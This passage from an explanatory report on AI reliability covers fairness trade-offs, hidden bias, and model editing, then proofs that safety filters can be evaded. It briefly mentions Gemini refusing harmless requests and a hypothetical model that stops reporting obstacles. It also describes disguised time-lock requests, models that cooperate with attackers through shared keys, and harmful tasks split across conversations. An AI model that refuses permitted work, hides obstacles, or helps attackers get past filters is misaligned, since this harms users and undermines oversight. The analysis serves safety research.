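| Confident and right | 680 | 20 | 700 |
| Confident and wrong | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Unsure and right | 130 | 20 | 150 |
| Unsure and wrong | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| Accuracy if the system always answers | 90% | 40% | 85% |
| Accuracy if it withholds unsure answers | 97% | 33% | 92% |

Abstaining raises overall accuracy by seven points but widens the gap between the groups from 50 points to 64. It helps group A because most of that group's errors are low-confidence answers, which the system withholds. Most of group B's errors are high-confidence answers, so the system keeps them, and it also withholds half of that group's correct answers.

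Shortcuts can produce confident errors of this kind. One of the five tasks was to find fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It may then be confidently wrong about a patient who has fluid but no tube. These patients matter most, because some have not yet been diagnosed or treated.

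Jones and colleagues proved that abstaining more raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below, provided the group's confidence scores, counted as negative when the answer is wrong, form a bell curve. This fits the results for a classifier that judged hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where the worst group started below 50% and got steadily worse. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the worst group improved from 65% to 75% when the classifier answered only half of all cases, while the second-worst group went from 77% to 95%.

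Jones and colleagues also trained the classifiers to minimise error for the group with the highest error before letting them abstain. The gaps between groups then shrank considerably, and abstaining helped every group. However, this training requires knowing which group each example belongs to.

Abstaining can also change which groups get answers. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three models that classify pictures by matching them to text descriptions, each set to answer about 80% of cases. When confidence was measured by the gap between the two highest label scores, a common method, the share of bird pictures answered was 13 to 22 percentage points below average in the least-answered group. Using the highest score alone reduced this shortfall to 4 to 6 points but raised the error rate among answered pictures by about 2 points.

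That might be a good trade, but it did not carry over to another dataset of ordinary objects in six settings, where the same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For one of the three models, adding random noise to the original measure gave more even coverage or fewer errors, and was no worse on the other.

A developer can instead limit the error rate for each group separately. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes such a method and its drawback, which is that a group with more errors will get fewer answers. Missing answers can also distort later research. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) compared tools that infer people's demographic group from their names. The tool that was most accurate on the names it classified produced the largest bias in an estimated age gap. Leaving names unclassified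 is harmless for such estimates only if it is unrelated to the outcome under study.

### Bias that a test no longer detects

Some fixes remove the signs of a fault but leave much of its cause. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) found this in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. Embeddings learned from ordinary text associate "nurse" with women and "captain" with men.

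One way to reduce this is to find the direction g, of length 1, that best separates male words from female ones, and replace each word's list w with

w − (w · g)g.

The new list has no component along g, so a test that measures gender along g gives zero. But the other numbers may also reflect gender. Suppose "nurse" is (0.5, 0.8, 0.1), "receptionist" is (0.4, 0.7, 0.2) and "captain" is (−0.5, 0.1, 0.8), where the first number measures gender. After the fix, all the first numbers are zero, but "nurse" is still seven times closer to "receptionist" than to "captain". A program given the original gender associations of a few words could estimate those of many others from their neighbours.

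Gonen and Goldberg examined two methods for debiasing word embeddings. Both greatly reduced bias as their designers had defined it, yet the distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected the old gender associations. Some of these words are close together for harmless reasons, such as nurses and receptionists often working in the same places. But a hiring program built on these embeddings could still learn to treat typically female occupations alike, and the designers' test would not detect this risk.

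Language models can have a similar fault. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in African American English and in standard American English, some of them in pairs with the same meaning. Without mentioning race, the researchers asked the models to describe the writers. They separately asked the models about African Americans.

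GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been trained on people's ratings of their answers. Their strongest associations were all positive when the question named African Americans, but all negative when only the use of African American English indicated race. The negative associations were worse than any stereotype of African Americans recorded in experiments with people since 1933. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in the dialect.

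Hofmann and colleagues found that training on human ratings widened the gap between overt and covert racial stereotypes in language models. A developer who tested a model only with direct questions about race would have concluded that the training had worked.

Abdullah and Orji (2026) also found an effect of dialect in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*. They gave ten open models 260 statements in African American English and the same statements in three other kinds of English, then measured how likely each model was to apply various adjectives to the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Negative adjectives were on average about 17% more likely after African American English than after standard American English, and all ten models showed the effect in the roommate scenario. Negative adjectives were also more likely after Nigerian Pidgin than after standard American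 English, but less likely after standard Nigerian English.

This evidence is weaker than the earlier study's. The differences were only modestly larger than those from trivial changes, such as whether the speaker likes red or blue. Some may reflect the models' difficulty with unfamiliar text, because Nigerian Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely as descriptions of a roommate. Abdullah and Orji measured the probabilities of words, not decisions about housing. Their results suggest that dialect still affects language models, but don't show how often someone would lose a flat because of it.

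### Many small edits to one model

A model's facts go out of date, and retraining a large model to correct one of them is expensive. Model editing instead changes some of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to change its answer to a particular question. The model also uses these weights for other answers, so an edit differs from a corrector, which leaves the model unchanged.

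*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested popular editing methods by applying many edits in sequence. At first the model slowly lost earlier edits and got worse at other tasks. Then it abruptly lost the ability to recall the edited facts, perform other tasks or take new edits.

The early losses don't reliably predict the later failure. If each edit spoiled 0.1% of the facts that remained, a model would still have 90% of its original facts after 100 edits and 37% after 1,000. A developer who extrapolated from the first 100 edits in this way would expect a slow decline and no collapse. Checking only whether the newest edit succeeded would be even less useful, because it doesn't test the older ones.

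Newer methods allow more edits before the model degrades. AlphaEdit (2024) restricts each edit to changes that have almost no effect on how the model processes a large sample of facts it should keep. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (2025), also by Gupta and colleagues, traces part of the damage to edited weights that grow much larger than the rest. The researchers limited this growth and stopped each edit earlier, which let them make 10,000 edits in sequence without reducing the model's performance on the other tasks they tested. The collapse was therefore a weakness of particular methods rather than an unavoidable result of editing.

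### A correction in a commercial product

In February 2024, people who asked Google's Gemini chatbot for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 got some that showed Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google had tuned the image generator to prevent a real fault, the failure to show a range of people. OpenAI's pictures of chief executives, for example, had shown almost exclusively men. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Google explained that its tuning had failed to account for requests that clearly should not show a range. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people while it worked on a fix.

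The correction made sense for generic requests such as "a doctor" but not for requests that specified a time and place. A test set of generic requests would have shown only the improvement. To find the new fault, Google needed to test requests that the system had handled correctly before the correction.

A new fault can also be much harder to notice than a wrong picture. Suppose a developer trains a model to take fewer improper actions while working, and the new version more often fails to mention an obstacle that blocked it, such as a missing file. The developer could instruct the model to report obstacles when it runs in the developer's own coding agent.

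Those instructions would be a layer in only one product. A company that used the model through its own software might need to write and test similar instructions itself. If the developer published the fault along with the improvement, that company would at least know what to look for.

### When the trade is worth making

A fix that creates a new fault can still be better than no fix. In Alavi's bird pictures, ignoring the background lowered one group's accuracy by 3.8 percentage points but raised the worst group's by 27. Most developers would accept that, and could then deal with the watermark too. Balancing the objects in UrbanCars was a much worse trade-off. Accuracy rose 9 points where only the object was misleading and 2 points where both cues were, but fell 49 points where only the background was. Accuracy on the usual mix also fell.

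Both fixes raised accuracy in the worst group, but they also moved errors between groups. A developer who looked only at worst-group accuracy would have approved both. Alavi recommends reporting accuracy for every group. For a system that abstains, the developer also needs to know how many answers each group gets.

How much each error matters depends on the product. A hospital might accept more false alarms to find more untreated patients (those without chest tubes), as long as doctors have time to check the alarms. It should not accept a system that improves its average accuracy by withholding judgment on doubtful X-rays if most of the remaining confident errors involve untreated patients.

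Developers can't weigh a fault that a fix has hidden. The debiased embeddings scored well on their designers' test, and GPT-4 gave favourable answers to direct questions about race, so neither result gave developers a reason to look for remaining harm. Gonen and Goldberg found it in the embeddings by measuring distances that the debiasing methods had not targeted. Hofmann and colleagues found it in GPT-4 by using prompts that didn't mention race.

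## Are there harmful requests that no filter can catch?

A filter's developer can also search for harmful requests that the filter misses and train it on them. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved that for some models, there are harmful requests that a filter with much less computing power than the model can't be trained to catch.

### What counts as a filter

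In the proof, a filter is any program that receives a request and either passes it to the model or rejects it. The developer can train the filter on any data and send the model trial requests, but once the filter is in use, its only input is the text of the request. It must also accept nearly all innocent requests, because otherwise a filter that rejected everything would count as a success.

A stack of filters can count as a single filter. If ten fast filters run side by side and the system blocks whatever any of them flags, the combination is still a fast program that accepts or rejects requests. Adding more fast filters this way therefore doesn't get around the proof.

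### What "computationally indistinguishable" means

In the proof, the filter has too little time to read some harmful requests that the model can read. The filter is like a mail room guard who has one minute to check each locked box, when opening one takes an hour of work. A few boxes contain dangerous instructions, but they all look the same from outside, so the guard can only guess which ones to stop. The model is like the recipient, who has an hour and can open a box and follow the instructions.

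Two kinds of request are computationally indistinguishable within a given time limit if no program can tell them apart in that time noticeably better than by guessing. They may still be quite different, and a program with more time might separate them easily.

A filter therefore catches disguised requests at about the same rate as it flags innocent ones. If it flags 1% of innocent requests, it catches about 1% of the disguised ones, and to catch 90% of the disguised ones it would have to flag about 90% of innocent requests. Whatever the threshold, a flag barely changes the odds that a request is harmful.

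### What the proof assumes about request filters

Ball and colleagues start with any ordinary model and any varied source of innocent requests. They prove that a modified model exists that behaves like the original on nearly all innocent requests but also acts on disguised harmful ones, which a much faster filter can't distinguish from innocent ones. The proof has six assumptions:

1. The filter is much faster than the model. If the model takes t steps to produce each token, the filter must take fewer than roughly t^ε, for some ε between 0 and 1.
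2. The filter has no access to the model's weights or activations while in use.
3. Innocent requests vary a great deal, and the filter has to accept nearly all of them.
4. Harmful requests are a small share of all possible messages, so innocent users almost never trigger the harmful behaviour by accident.
5. Time-lock puzzles exist. Someone can make such a puzzle quickly, but nobody else can solve it without a set number of steps, one after another, even with many processors. Ball and colleagues use a 1996 design that nobody has proved secure, though cryptographers have decades of experience with it.
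6. The model can be one that someone has built to act on disguised requests. It doesn't need to share a secret with the user.

The proof requires a very large gap in speed between the filter and the model. If ε were 0.5 and the model took a trillion steps, the proof would cover only filters that took fewer than a million. A filter that took a tenth as many steps as the model would be far too slow for the proof to apply. Ball and colleagues correctly point out that real guard models are much smaller than the largest chatbots, but this doesn't establish that the gap is wide enough.

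### Filters on answers

A disguised request still has to produce a useful answer. If that answer is a plain set of instructions for making a weapon, an output classifier may well recognise it, even though no fast input classifier could have caught the request. The result for request filters therefore doesn't show that a stack that also checks answers would fail.

Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about answer filters, which receive both the request and the answer. It is stronger in one respect, because it applies even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But it covers only harm that is very hard to judge, and they acknowledge that an answer filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

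The paper gives the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude clients with certain characteristics. In the theorem, a "harmfulness measure" represents an answer's eventual effect on the world, and calculating it can take far more computing power than either the model or the filter has. If, as before, time-lock puzzles exist and ordinary answers vary a lot, then there is a model and a harmfulness measure for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful answers from ordinary ones. The proof constructs the measure as well as the model, so it doesn't show that any particular real harm is this hard to detect.

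### Filters that rewrite requests

Some filters rewrite a suspicious request instead of rejecting it, which might destroy anything hidden in the wording. Ball and colleagues proved that this can fail too, but their proof needs stronger assumptions. The attacker and the model must share a secret key, and there must be a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in the text, that nobody can detect without the key and that survives every edit the filter may make.

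The theorem covers only a limited class of edits, such as those that preserve the meaning of a request. Current techniques can't produce watermarks that survive all possible edits, and a filter that could replace the whole text would remove the mark. The theorem also doesn't cover filters that rewrite answers.

### Harm assembled from acceptable parts

A filter can also fail when every item it passes is acceptable. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is made of functions that can each be harmless on their own. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues pointed out in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that a user could request these functions in separate conversations and then combine them. A filter that judges each answer separately can't detect the harm, even with more computing power, because the evidence is in the other conversations.

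In principle, even a filter that permits only two answers can leak any text, one binary digit at a time, if the model follows complicated instructions perfectly and the system places few limits on requests. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that a provider could avoid this by allowing only a fixed list of requests and answers and checking every combination in advance. But there could be far too many combinations to check in practice, and the model would be little more than a lookup table.

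The attacker has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. A user can get every letter of the alphabet from a chatbot, but can't use them to spell out a secret recipe without already knowing it. This makes the method least useful to novices, although they may sometimes get the overall plan from the model too.

A monitor that looks at a user's whole history can detect a harmful task split across several requests with fewer false alarms. Suppose a task has five parts, and each month 10,000 harmless users ask for any given part but only 20 ask for all five. A filter that blocked one part to stop an attacker would refuse 10,000 harmless users, while a monitor that flagged only accounts that had requested all five would wrongly flag 20. The attacker could still evade the monitor by spreading the requests over several accounts or several companies' products.

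Glukhov and colleagues also applied Henry Rice's 1953 theorem, which implies that no program can determine, for every other program, whether that program behaves acceptably. Strictly, the theorem doesn't apply to real computers, because their memory is limited, but detecting malicious software is hard in practice too. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) continues this line of work.

### Harmful answers that training leaves possible

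Developers usually combine filters with safety training, so the model may still refuse a request that gets past the filter. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) studied the two together in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. They call training "support-preserving" if every answer the model could give before training remains possible afterwards, however unlikely. A "bounded filter" can query the model at most q times per request, for instance by drawing q answers, before it chooses what to return.

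The main proposition is that if some harmful answers remain possible, then for each q there is a nonzero rate of harmful answers that no such filter can get below. This limit is weaker than it seems, because training that cuts the chance of a harmful answer from one in 100 to one in 100 million is still support-preserving. Standard language models give every possible text some probability above zero, so the definition fits almost any kind of training.

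The proposition also holds only if the filter has to return one of the model's answers. A filter that could refuse could reduce harm to zero by refusing everything. Even without that option, the limit can be tiny. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, independently on each try, and the filter recognises harm perfectly. The filter returns a harmful answer only if all q answers are harmful, which happens 0.01% of the time when q is 4 and one time in 10 quadrillion when q is 16.

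Dutt and colleagues sketch proofs of two more demanding limits. The first uses cryptography to construct harmful answers that no efficient filter can reliably remove. The second applies to filters that receive only statistical summaries of the model's behaviour. In the worst case, the share of harmful answers that remains is at least proportional to d/m, where d measures the complexity of the harmful set and m is the number of queries. This limit also approaches zero as m grows.

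They also measured how often harmful answers got through on prompts designed to elicit them. The table shows results for a filter that draws several answers and returns the one with the lowest keyword-based risk score.

| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

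If the tries had been independent and the filter perfect, 16 queries would have cut all of these rates to almost zero. The rates fell much more slowly, which suggests that some prompts got harmful answers nearly every time or that the filter often missed harmful answers.

Dutt and colleagues conclude that the rates level off above zero, but all three were still falling at the largest budget. They also used keywords to decide which answers counted as harmful. If this method mislabelled some harmless answers as harmful, the measured rate could stay above zero even with a perfect filter. Dutt and colleagues caution that these rates aren't definitive lower bounds. Their paper usefully treats training and filtering as one system, but it doesn't show that a well-built system must let through a substantial amount of harm.

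### Worst cases and averages

The miss rates in earlier sections are averages over some collection of requests, while Ball and colleagues' result is about the worst case. It shows that requests a filter can't catch can exist, but not how often people send them or how much work it takes to make one.

Let s be the share of harmful requests that are disguised in this way. If a filter has recall R on the other harmful requests and a false-positive rate of F, its overall recall is about

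(1 − s)R + sF.

With the running example's 90% recall and 1% false positives, overall recall would be 89.1% if 1% of harmful requests were disguised, and 45.5% if half were. The proof doesn't establish s, the share that are disguised. It may be close to zero among ordinary users and much higher among skilled attackers, who can choose the worst case.

The proof also depends on an unusual model. In an earlier version of *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) called the behaviour of the models they construct "contrived and deliberately pathological". In *Lecture 18*, notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) emphasise that the proof doesn't show that any given deployed model is open to such an attack.

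Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. In 2016, attackers used a flaw that had seemed artificial to steal over $60 million from a program on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. Some evidence of this already exists for language models. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes a follow-up study in which researchers used a much simpler disguise to get forbidden information from commercial chatbots. A developer could probably train a filter to recognise that disguise, but the study shows that ordinary models can act on requests their filters fail to understand.

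### Filters outside the proof

These theorems don't cover filters that use the model's activations, such as the probe in Anthropic's cascade. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) recommends this approach because external guards have no access to the model's internals. It may be particularly useful against disguised requests, since a model has to recover the hidden request before acting on it, which could leave traces in the activations. But nobody has proved that a probe would find these traces, and Glukhov and colleagues warn that it could be hard to guarantee that such methods are reliable.

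The main theorem also doesn't cover a request filter with as much computing power as the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald explain that such a filter might still be vulnerable to inputs designed to fool it, and that making it trustworthy could be as hard as making the model trustworthy. They add that a developer could use an equally capable filter in place of the untrusted model. This last point is less convincing in practice, because a large model trained only to judge requests can't necessarily do the other model's work.

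If the model cooperates with the attacker, disguised requests can also get past a filter with as much computing power as the model, or more. Ball and colleagues proved this for any efficient filter that examines only the request, provided that the model and attacker share a secret key or the model has a public key. These results rely on more standard cryptographic assumptions than time-lock puzzles.

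### Building in judgment or raising the attacker's cost

Ball and colleagues conclude that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. They argue that safe filtering requires about as much computing power as the model uses, and access to the model's weights and design. They therefore want government auditors to have that access, and they argue that investment in safety must at least match investment in capability.

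Ball and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. This system would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own, and it could act as a guardrail for other systems. Bengio and colleagues accept that a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then still use the untrusted system.

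The theorems support only part of this conclusion. They show that weak external filters can't guarantee safety for every possible model, but not that building judgment into a model would provide that guarantee. Attackers already get past models' own refusals. The requirement on computing power also applies to each request a filter checks, not to how a company divides its research budget.

Glukhov and colleagues draw a more practical lesson from their impossibility results. Computer security often deals with problems that have no complete solution, and engineers manage the risk by controlling access and monitoring users. A filter that attackers can eventually get past may still be worthwhile if it makes their work harder.

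Suppose an attacker needs 50 attempts to find a harmful request that the filter misses, and each failed attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting the account suspended. The attacker has only about an 8% chance of finding that request before being suspended. If the attack needed only five attempts, the chance would be about 81%. Suspensions stop providing this protection once someone publishes a working method, because later attackers can succeed on their first attempt.
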